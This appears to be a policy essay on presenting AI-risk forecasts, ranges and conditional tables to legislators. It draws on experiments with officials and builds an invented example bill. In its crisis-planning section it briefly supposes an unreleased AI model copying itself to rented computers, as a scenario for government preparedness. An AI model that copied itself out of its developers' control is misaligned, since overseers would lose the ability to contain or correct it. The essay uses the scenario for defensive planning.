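Someone who expects a gain of 2 points, sees a result of 4 and moves to 3 has closed half the gap, so their k is 0.5. A rational reader gives more weight to precise results and no extra weight to welcome ones. In one analysis, k was 0.17 higher for good news than for bad. In a stricter analysis that kept only values of k between 0 and 1, the difference was 0.08 and could have been due to chance. Participants also seemed to respond too little to the width of the error margins, but only one of three tests showed this clearly.

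Small biases like these can add up. In a simulation of someone reading six studies in a row, the typical participant ended up expecting a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for an unbiased reader. The participant's range of plausible values was also about a third too narrow. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programs.

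Wide margins did affect decisions about money. In another part of the experiment, 308 participants divided a small fund of real money between cash payments to families, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide margins around the results for cash payments gave that program 8.4 percentage points less of the fund and gave research 5.7 points more. Vivalt and Coville roughly estimate that the reduction for cash payments would have been 14.5 points if participants had read the margins correctly.

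The form of the margin also matters. In a follow-up, online workers received 100 tokens and said how many they would pay to see a study's result. The researchers described the same study's precision either as a 95% confidence interval, a common kind of error margin, or as the number of people in the study.

| Description of the study | Tokens offered for the most precise study | Tokens offered for the least precise study |
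|---|---|---|
| What a fully rational reader would pay | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Number of people in the study | 25.9 | 14.6 |

Participants barely distinguished good studies from bad ones when shown intervals, and did somewhat better when shown the number of people. They would also pay more for a 99% interval than for the matching 95% interval, although both contain the same information.

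An analyst could therefore write that an average cost "comes from 20 incidents" instead of giving an interval around it. For AI losses this would need a warning, because 20 incidents will usually include none of the very costly ones. Officials may also overlook the number of incidents, since those surveyed by Spohn and colleagues hardly reacted to the size of a study.

### Whether ranges cost trust

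Charles Manski recommends publishing ranges, but some officials resist because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. The experiments on this fear used the general public. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single number, another also saw a range, and a third saw the number with a verbal warning. The table gives average trust on a seven-point scale, with the unemployment text as the example.

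| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| "1,484,000" people unemployed | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a warning that it "could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust in the number when it was given with a range could be due to chance. The verbal warning clearly reduced trust in the number. It also slightly reduced trust in the writers, but a second experiment did not replicate that effect. CBO's practice is close to the third row. Its estimate for the railway safety bill gave one figure and warned that spending on spills could be higher or lower. If legislators react as the public did, CBO is using the version that reduces trust the most.

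Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the Covid pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also read that the range was 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. In a further test with 2,309 people in the UK, the researchers found the same small effect for projections of future deaths, which resemble forecasts of AI harm more closely than unemployment figures do.

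Average reactions to ranges hide the minority of readers who react badly. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in earlier studies, between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. A legislator who reacts badly and sits on a committee with power over a budget office could make trouble for that office.

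The ranges for AI would also be far wider. The unemployment range extended about 5% either side of the estimate, and the top of the Covid range was 3.4 times the bottom. The middle half of the forecasts for a major epidemic in 2028 covered a 200-fold range. People might trust a source less for publishing such a wide range, or they might hardly notice its width. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, readers who saw a range four times as wide did not find the number clearly more uncertain than other readers did. An analyst who publishes a very wide range should probably say so in words.

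### Reading the scale of a harm

To use a conditional table, a reader has to notice that 100 incidents are much worse than 10. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested whether officials respond to differences of that size. Their 191 participants worked in 22 US federal agencies and mostly held senior posts. They read descriptions of six invented programs and chose the highest cost, from under $1,000 to $1 billion, at which they would still fund each program.

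Toma and Bell varied how many people a program reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed a final outcome, such as vaccination, or only an earlier step, such as clicking on an advertisement. Together these determined each program's total impact. The researchers measured the officials' response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the value they placed on a program for each 1% change in its impact. An elasticity of 1 would mean that officials valued programs in proportion to their impact, so a program with ten times the impact would be worth ten times as much to them. The officials' elasticity was 0.33.

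Two displays improved the response. One put two versions of a program side by side, and the other, an impact calculator, showed the yearly cost per person helped beside each possible price. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* also reports results for 500 members of the US public, some of whom saw both displays together. The last column of the table below gives each elasticity as a multiple.

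| Reader and display | Elasticity | Value given to a program with ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, one program at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
| Officials, with the impact calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Officials, two versions side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times |
| Public, one program at a time | 0.21 | 1.6 times |
| Public, with both aids | 0.60 | 4.0 times |

The weak response may partly reflect real preferences. An official might want any new program, whatever its size, or might know that the budget has a limit. But the calculator only did arithmetic that the officials could have done themselves, so if it changed their answers, their first answers were at least partly due to a failure to work out what the numbers meant.

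The officials were especially insensitive to the number of people reached, with an elasticity of 0.24. If legislators responded to the number of incidents in the same way, 100 incidents in the example bill's table would seem to them about three times as bad as one, although the invented average cost is 100 times as high. The comparison is loose because the officials were valuing benefits, while the table lists losses.

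A conditional table puts its rows side by side, which should help. It could also include the calculator. If the example bill prevented 10 ordinary incidents a year, it would cost $4 million per incident prevented, while the invented average incident costs $7.4 million. A member can compare those two figures without further arithmetic.

The side-by-side display and the calculator worked mainly by lowering the value officials gave to weak programs, so advocates of a weak bill may not welcome them. Officials who had used one of these aids did no better on later programs without it, which suggests that a single training session with a good table would not be enough. As in most of these studies, the participants were probably more interested in evidence than their colleagues. Toma and Bell recruited many of them through agencies' evaluation staff, and only 13% of the people they invited completed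 the survey.

### Odds in numbers and in words

Intelligence agencies have long preferred words such as "likely" to percentages, partly because they fear that percentages look more scientific than they are and make leaders bolder. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern with 407 national security officials at two US military colleges, most of them officers around the rank of colonel.

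One scenario described a plan to rescue hostages in Syria. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if so, soldiers were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% in place of those phrases. Among 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and those who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for more information. Among the other 208, who judged three different missions, numbers reduced support by only 0.10 points, which could be due to chance. Numbers didn't make either group bolder, but the evidence that they make officials more cautious is mixed.

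Multiplying 65% by 80% gives 52%, barely better than a coin toss, which may explain some of the officials' caution. Readers told only "likely" and "very likely" instead can't work this out, and those words sound like good odds. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the officials thought harder about the risk or disliked acting on a percentage.

Many politicians would struggle with that multiplication. The Royal Statistical Society reported in 2012 that only 40% of 97 British MPs knew that the chance of two heads in two coin tosses is 25%. When the society asked 101 MPs about ten years later, 52% got it right, though with samples this small the improvement could be random. An analyst who tells members that the example bill's invented catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year should also print the 18% chance over ten years, because few members will calculate it.

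Verbal odds can also hide large differences between small probabilities. The lowest of the seven terms on the officials' scale, "remote", covered everything from 0% to 14%. In the example bill, the three forecasters' invented yearly chances of catastrophe run from 0.1% to 10%. All three would count as "remote", although only the highest would justify the bill on catastrophes alone.

Readers also attach their own meanings to the words. Friedman and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which people typically took "very unlikely" to mean about 8%. If an analyst used that phrase for the invented 2% risk, a member who took it to mean 8% would put the expected yearly loss at $80 million instead of $20 million. The member would then wrongly think the bill could pay for itself by preventing catastrophes alone.

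The UN's climate panel uses set phrases for probability, so that "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues tested these phrases on members of the public in 24 countries. Readers took them to mean chances closer to 50% than the panel intended, and printing the numerical range beside each phrase reduced the error. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017), Ho, Budescu and colleagues tested a vocabulary built from the meanings people already give the words. Readers understood it better than the official vocabularies of the climate panel and of US and British intelligence.

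### Officials' own odds

Some proposals would make officials or licensed experts supply probabilities as well as read them. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would have to judge how probable a catastrophe is. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyzed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. The officials estimated the chance that statements such as "NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined" were true, and also made some forecasts.

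Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

Officials who spent about two minutes reading a warning about earlier participants' overconfidence scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). Even with the warning, they did worse than someone who always said 50%.

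The 2017 study found that officials made less accurate estimates in percentages than in words, because they chose more extreme values. The gap came mostly from the weakest performers, and the better-performing half of officials showed no clear difference. The larger study found as much overconfidence with words as with numbers. On this evidence, using words would do little to protect a legislature from an overconfident adviser.

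Neither study shows how well officials judge a 2% risk. The questions were about ordinary facts and near-term events, and even the statements that officials considered improbable were often true. Catastrophes almost never happen in a given year, so an official who is equally overconfident about them could either overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Leaders sometimes get conflicting odds and have to combine them in their heads. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60% and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called the decision "a 55-45 situation" and explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. He treated a probability near 50% as meaning that nobody knew,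 which does little harm when the estimates are 40% and 60%. The estimates from the example bill's three forecasters are too far apart to have such a natural middle.

### Evidence that members don't want

Clear numbers may still fail to persuade a politician who dislikes what they imply. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues tested 954 Danish politicians and found that they were more likely to misread data that contradicted their existing views. The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this, but it increased the effect of the politicians' prior views. Adding more tables to a briefing may therefore fail to settle an argument about AI regulation.

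Other studies have found that evidence can change officials' views. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipal officials, mainly mayors, who are closer to legislators than the participants in most studies. The officials were willing to pay to learn research results, and they changed their beliefs after seeing them. In the second experiment, mayors who learned that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. This result may not carry over to AI, because few people object to reminder letters on principle, while many politicians have firm views on regulating technology companies. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reports an experiment in which strong evidence shifted the attitudes of US local officials.

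A disappointing result can make officials less willing to run more experiments, even when they accept it. For a 2024 working paper, Briscese and List showed US policymakers the result of a large field experiment in which a widely used policy had failed. The policymakers had been too optimistic about the policy and lowered their opinion of it, but they then wanted fewer experiments. A legislature that funds yearly trials of AI's dangers, like the Active Site trial with novices in a laboratory, might lose interest in them after a result that embarrasses the sponsors.

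Who recommends a policy and where the evidence comes from can matter as much to policymakers as the measured effect. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programs to raise school enrollment in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*. They would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the program, and 6.4 points smaller if the evidence came from their own country. Both differences are larger than the full effect of most such programs. Evidence about AI laws will often come from abroad, since few places have had one for long, and legislators may discount it for that reason alone.

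Politicians also have the usual biases when choosing between options, sometimes more strongly than other people. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than citizens to keep spending on a failing project and to prefer whichever option was labeled as the existing policy. Their willingness to take risks also depended heavily on whether the same outcomes were described as gains or losses. The example bill could be described as preventing half of all incidents or as leaving half to happen, so a fair table would show both counts.

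### Seventy briefings on AI

The only evidence here about lawmakers and AI comes from one paper. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the others came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

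García Martínez judged that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. One staffer said that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. MPs typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituents' problems. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building an unacceptably dangerous system. A probability forecast means little to someone who believes this, because they have already decided that the event won't happen.

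One in three of the lawmakers agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, which meant acknowledging concern that AI could cause human extinction. The main tool was a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", signed by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies. The statement gives no probability or date. García Martínez found that asserting the risk alone invited doubt, while the list of signatories made parliamentarians take it seriously. This fits the finding that policymakers value a trusted expert's recommendation.

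The numbers García Martínez reports using successfully were poll results, such as 87% public support for making developers prove their systems are safe before release. Lawmakers also needed points they could repeat in their own words to constituents and colleagues. They could probably do that with "If 10 incidents, then $74 million on average", but not with a spread of possible losses from a simulation.

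This testimony comes from an organization that wants AI regulation. The lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, so they may have been more open to the subject than their colleagues. The organization did not randomly assign some of them to hear a probability instead of a list of names, so there is no comparison group. The one-in-three figure shows that some politicians will endorse a grave warning without a number, but it isn't evidence that a number would have put them off.

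### What a direct comparison would take

None of these studies gave the same legislators a table, a scenario and a probability forecast of the same risk, so any ranking of the three formats is an inference from experiments that tested parts of them. Conditional tables have the best support, because Toma and Bell's side-by-side display worked on real officials. But those officials were shown how large each program's impact was. A conditional table leaves out how likely each row is, so its readers have to judge that themselves, which no one in these studies had to do.

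The closest evidence on scenarios is still research on the conjunction fallacy, in which professional forecasters rated a detailed story as more likely than a plainer event that included it. Percentages seem safer than words for conveying probabilities, but the rescue scenario used only chances of 35% and above. How an elected politician would react to "0.3% a year" is an open question. They might round it to zero or, after picturing the event, treat it as a serious threat.

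An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning each legislator one format, with identical facts about a fictional bill, and asking how they would vote and how likely they think the harm is. Answers to the second question would show whether readers of a scenario or a table had come up with their own probability.

An experiment comparing four formats would have difficulty finding enough legislators. If 13% of the 535 members of Congress took part, as in Toma and Bell's study, there would be about 17 participants per format. An 80% chance of detecting even a 28-point difference in support, the largest effect that Spohn and colleagues found, would require about 46. The same response rate among the roughly 7,400 US state legislators would give about 960 participants, or 240 per format, enough to detect a difference of around 13 points. The Danish study recruited 954 politicians, so a sample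 of that size is possible.

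## Choosing and combining formats for an AI bill

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best guide to choosing a format is the decision members face. A single AI bill can involve several decisions. It may spend money, set up a fund, put duties on companies, delay those duties until some condition is met, and tell agencies how to handle a crisis.

| Decision | The missing fact | Format that supplies it | Format that misleads |
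|---|---|---|---|
| Setting an appropriation | What the agency will spend | Point estimate | Worst-case scenario |
| Sizing a reserve or insurance backstop | How large a loss the fund must survive | Conditional table by size of loss | Expected value alone |
| Deciding whether to regulate at all | How much harm the bill would stop | Break-even share, checked against forecasts with and without the bill | One detailed scenario |
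| Writing a trigger into law | Which visible change means that the risk has risen | Conditional forecast | Forecast of a date |
| Planning for emergencies | What officials would have to do, and with what powers | Set of scenarios | The single most likely future |

### Appropriations, reserves and the choice to regulate

Choosing a format for the appropriation is easy. If the example bill's invented $40 million a year pays for federal inspectors, the agency will spend about that much whether or not anything goes wrong, and Congress has to write one sum into law. A story about emptied bank accounts doesn't help members judge how many inspectors the agency can hire and train in a year.

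A reserve is harder to size because the money has to be available when a catastrophe happens. The example bill's expected catastrophe loss of $20 million a year would be a fair yearly price for insurance, but it is a poor guide to how large a reserve should be. Saving $20 million a year would take 50 years to build a reserve of $1 billion, ignoring interest, and there is a 64% chance that a catastrophe would happen before then.

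In a 2014 brief for Congress on the terrorism insurance program, RAND gave a more useful kind of figure, the federal cost of attacks of different sizes. For attacks with losses of $14 billion to $26 billion, ending the program could raise federal spending by $1.5 billion to $7 billion, because fewer businesses would have insurance and more would need disaster aid. For losses above about $50 billion, the government would spend less without the program. CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* (2015) concluded that taxpayers would face less financial risk without the program. The two findings are compatible if most of that risk comes from the largest attacks, a pattern that an average would hide. RAND's figures depend on a guess that the share of businesses buying terrorism cover would drop from 63% to 21%, and RAND considers the evidence for that drop quite uncertain.

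Members deciding whether to regulate at all can compare the break-even share with the reduction in harm implied by two forecasts, one assuming the bill passes and one assuming it doesn't. A detailed scenario is the least useful format for this decision because it covers only one path to harm.

### Running a bill through many futures

Sometimes members disagree too much about the future for any forecast to settle the matter. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book from RAND, proposed dropping the question "What will the long-term future bring?" and asking which actions today would serve long-term interests. Their approach, robust decision making, starts from a proposed policy instead of a prediction. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis backward:

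1. Members and analysts agree on the goals, the options and what they are unsure about.
2. A computer tests the policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions that make the policy fail.
4. Members consider how likely those conditions are, and whether a change to the policy would protect against them at an acceptable cost.

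A small version works for the example bill. It uses three invented values for each of three unknowns: 1, 10 or 50 ordinary incidents a year; a yearly chance of catastrophe of 0.1%, 2% or 10%; and a bill that prevents 20%, 40% or 60% of all harm. The bill costs more than it saves in 12 of the 27 possible futures, all of which have 1 or 10 ordinary incidents a year. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 2% never changes whether the bill saves more than it costs, so members who disagree about those two numbers would do better to ask for a good count of ordinary incidents.

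That finding depends on the grid. If the bill prevented half of all harm and there were 10 incidents a year, it would fail at 0.1% and pass at 2%, but the 27 futures do not include that case. Failing in 12 of the 27 futures also does not mean the bill has a 44% chance of failure, because the analyst picked the values and some combinations may be far more likely than others.

### Expected value and regret

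Analysts can use the same futures to compare designs. Suppose a sponsor offers a cheaper version with a trigger. Companies would only have to report incidents, at an invented cost of $4 million a year, until reports reached 25 in a year. The full duties would then start, but because they would start a little late, they would prevent 35% of harm instead of 40%.

The table shows each option's total yearly cost, which is the cost of the law plus the harm that still happens, assuming a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe. The figure in parentheses is the regret, or how much more the option costs than the best option in that future. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

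| Option | Quiet (1 incident) | Middling (10 incidents) | Busy (50 incidents) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bill | 27 (0) | 94 (0) | 390 (116) | 116 |
| Bill as written | 56 (29) | 96 (2) | 274 (0) | 29 |
| Bill with a trigger | 31 (4) | 98 (4) | 298 (24) | 24 |

A member who chooses by expected value needs a probability for each column, and the best choice depends on whose probabilities they use. No bill is best if the busy future has a 2% chance, while the bill as written is best if that future has a 50% chance and the others have 25% each.

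Minimizing the largest regret doesn't require probabilities. Under that rule, the best choice is the bill with a trigger, which is at most $24 million worse than the best option in any listed future. But the most extreme future on the list usually decides the result, however unlikely it is. Adding a future with 100 incidents raises the trigger version's largest regret to $42 million, and the best choice becomes the bill as written. An advocate could exploit this by choosing which futures to list, as easily as by choosing the rows of a conditional table.

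In robust decision making, analysts keep the options open and work out what a member would have to believe to prefer each one. The trigger version is better than no bill if the busy future has more than about a 4% chance. The bill as written is better than the trigger version once the busy future is roughly as likely as the quiet one. Members may still disagree about whether the busy future's chance is above or below 4%, but debating that is easier than agreeing on a full forecast.

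### Two decisions it informed

The clearest public case is a long-range water plan that the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California wrote in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 futures, and in 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. High costs came only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by 10% or more, less of it soaked into the aquifers, and climate change hurt imported supplies more than expected.

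The agency then kept its plan but added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years. It would also check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. These changes cut the number of high-cost futures from 120 to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that the approach helped the agency win support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change, because they could see where the plan failed without accepting a climate forecast.

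A case from Congress is closer to AI, although the effect on the decision is less certain. In September 2007 CBO estimated that a bill to extend terrorism insurance would cost $8.4 billion over ten years. According to the insurance website InsureReinsure (2007), the estimate raised concerns under the House rule that new spending needs matching savings and delayed the vote by at least a week.

RAND ran a model of the program thousands of times, varying 17 assumptions. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack costing more than $40 billion and how much a future Congress would pay businesses that had no insurance. CBO and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing. Under almost any other assumption, the program saved taxpayers money.

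Lempert and colleagues, describing RAND's own work, say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, and Congress did renew the program. But InsureReinsure had already reported that the bill had wide support and was expected to pass, so the analysis probably affected the argument about cost more than the vote. CBO's assumption was reasonable for an agency that estimates bills as written, but members saw the $8.4 billion figure without the assumption that produced it.

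### Triggers that anyone can check

The terrorism program also shows how to write a trigger into law. The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies that an event was an act of terrorism, and the secretary cannot certify one with insured losses of $5 million or less. Total losses must then pass $200 million before payments start, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. Dollar thresholds cover only the size of an event, so someone must also judge whether it was terrorism. The law gives that judgement to the secretary alone, who may not delegate it, and no court can review it.

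The renewal bill that the House Committee on Financial Services approved in 2026 would require Treasury to announce within 30 days that it was considering an event, and to decide within 90 days of the announcement. If the secretary missed the second deadline, the event could never qualify. The bill would also raise the $5 million minimum to $10 million from 2029. Its sponsor had first proposed $25 million, so the $10 million figure is a political compromise, like the severity thresholds in California's AI law.

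Under that bill, an undecided case counts as a "no", which hurts policyholders but is at least clear. A safety law should probably do the opposite and start the duties unless an official finds in writing that the condition has not been met. Otherwise an understaffed or pressured regulator could block the law by doing nothing.

Waiting for losses makes sense for insurance, which pays after the event, but preventive measures often have to start earlier. Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each trigger to the evidence that matters in its field. Help for displaced workers can wait for observed job losses. Security rules should depend on what AI systems can do and whether that gives attackers an advantage over defenders. One of their examples is AI becoming able to complete software projects lasting several weeks without help.

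A weakness of triggers based on ability is that leading AI tests often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. The best systems then score so high that the test no longer separates them. A statute that named a particular test could be obsolete before a regulator had written the rules. It would be safer for the statute to describe the ability, name the agency that measures it, and let the agency replace the test.

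People can also dispute whether an AI system has crossed a threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that such disagreements can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. AI developers publish quite different thresholds for dangerous abilities, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has passed one.

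A count of reported incidents, like the trigger of 25 a year in the invented example, is easier to check. If unrelated incidents average 10 a year, chance alone would set off that trigger only about once in 20,000 years. But one flaw shared by many companies could cause 100 incidents in a day without any lasting change in the risk. Companies that want to avoid the full duties also have a reason to under-report. The law would need to count incidents with the same cause as one and punish failures to report.

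### Planning for crises by what a government can do

A trigger is of little use if nobody is ready to act when it is met. Emergency planners usually start by ranking risks by likelihood and impact, which works badly for new risks. From 2008 to 2020 an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as they did Covid. The UK's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which excludes many AI risks.

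Mengesha and colleagues proposed an alternative in August 2026. They ask what capabilities a government would need across many possible AI crises. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, somebody would have to detect the copy, one agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need legal power to make the cloud company shut the copy down.

The researchers first build a library of 28 scenarios, chosen for variety rather than likelihood, in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. They then rate each capability against each scenario, considering whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether it has a substitute, how well it would work, and what harm it would do to others. Finally, they apply a decision rule. One rule favors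 capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, and another favors those needed only in the worst cases.

In a pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis by themselves. Mobilizing institutions could do so in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use could in 32%. Twelve of the 13 needed advance preparation. If the ranking holds up, a legislature could fund the top items before its members agree on any forecast. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with two steps that cost very little: naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts officials could actually call on at AI companies and in allied governments.

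The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this ranking is thin. They assigned the ratings themselves, and no capability was rated more than twice. The method also isn't neutral, because without probabilities every scenario in the library counts equally. In an older US exercise, 12 of 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism, which tilted the resulting list of capabilities toward terrorism. The method can help a legislature decide what to have ready, but it doesn't specify triggers for spending money on the more expensive items.

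### One page on the example bill

A staff analyst could combine the formats on a single page. Everything on the page below is invented, including the forecasters.

*Cost to the government.* $40 million a year, or $200 million over five years, for inspectors.

*Harm the bill is meant to reduce.* Companies reported 9 ordinary incidents last year. The rows are not equally likely.

| If this happens in one year | Typical total cost | Average total cost | Forecast chance of this many or more next year |
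|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary incident | $1 million | $7.4 million | 90% (developers' association) to 99% (university panel) |
| 10 ordinary incidents | $40 million | $74 million | 20% (developers' association) to 70% (university panel) |
| 100 ordinary incidents | $630 million | $739 million | 0.5% (developers' association) to 8% (university panel) |
| 1 catastrophe | $1 billion | $1 billion | 0.1% (developers' association) to 10% (university panel) |

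The bill breaks even if it prevents 5.4 average incidents a year, which is 54% of them if 10 would otherwise occur and 5% if 100 would.

This worst-case scenario is for emergency planning only and is not a forecast. Thieves use an AI model to steal $1 billion overnight. The draft bill gives the company 15 days to report the theft.

Each extra percentage point in the yearly chance of a catastrophe adds $10 million to the expected yearly harm. If the companies covered by the bill are involved in only a quarter of incidents, the bill cannot break even with 10 ordinary incidents a year. The average cost per incident is based on 20 incidents and is probably too low.

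### Why the page has these parts

The government's cost comes first, on its own line, because it is the only sum members are voting to spend and the one budget rules require. Subtracting the expected savings from it would turn a firm number into a guess.

A member who distrusts all forecasts can still read the costs in the table. The table also puts the rows side by side, which helped officials notice differences in scale in Toma and Bell's experiment. The last column adds the likelihoods that a conditional table leaves out. It gives the lowest and highest forecasts instead of a middle one, because the choice between a median and an average can decide whether the bill passes the test. The forecasters' names let members judge possible bias. For example, a member may reasonably discount a low figure from companies the bill would regulate.

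The break-even count of 5.4 incidents appears with its shares because it means little without them. The worst case is included because no other line on the page would reveal the 15-day deadline. The words "not a forecast" are in the text itself because a similar warning in the caption of the UK's Covid slides did little good.

The last part lets members update the page when an amendment or a new forecast arrives. The $10 million rule works like CBO's figures for a change of 0.1 percentage point.

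### Three objections

The page has fewer than 300 words, and a member with only five minutes can stop after the table. The pilot tests by Spohn and colleagues also suggest that adding a few more facts does little harm. Not every bill needs the whole page. If a bill has no emergency provisions, staff can cut the worst case first, and a bill that only orders a study needs just the first line.

A more serious objection is that nonpartisan staff should not pick forecasters. Anyone who chooses whom to quote can move the range, and a budget office that looks biased loses its value to both parties. The best protection is a written rule that the legislature adopts before any bill arrives. The rule could admit every forecast with a defined event, a date, named authors and a panel of some minimum size. It could then require staff to print the lowest and highest of these forecasts. Kentucky's legislature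 did something similar when it fixed the rows of its conditional tables by statute.

Such a rule would still require judgement. Somebody would have to decide whether a forecast of "serious AI harm" concerns the same event as the bill, and a group that wanted to widen the range could organize a panel of like-minded people. Members could also supply their own estimates, as they already can in CBO's economic workbook. In a version for AI bills, they could enter the yearly number of incidents, the chance of a catastrophe and the share of harm that the bill would prevent, and staff would be responsible for the arithmetic.

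The last objection is that members will quote only the largest figure, in this case $1 billion. Some will, but publishing a single number doesn't stop people from quoting other figures either. When CBO published its $8.4 billion estimate in 2007, the Consumer Federation of America published *CBO Estimate Finds Terrorism Insurance Expansion Would Cost Taxpayers Tens of Billions* (2007). The same estimate included $10.4 billion of spending in the first ten years and $13.7 billion afterwards, before subtracting money the government would recover. Representative Barney Frank, who supported the bill, said the program "doesn't spend a penny unless there is an attack", as InsureReinsure reported.

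Both sides could therefore use the same official estimate to support their case, and a reader who saw only the headline figure could not easily tell why they differed. The one-page briefing puts the $1 billion in the same row as its forecast chance of 0.1% to 10%. A member can still quote the figure without the chance, but an opponent or a journalist with the same page can supply it in one sentence.
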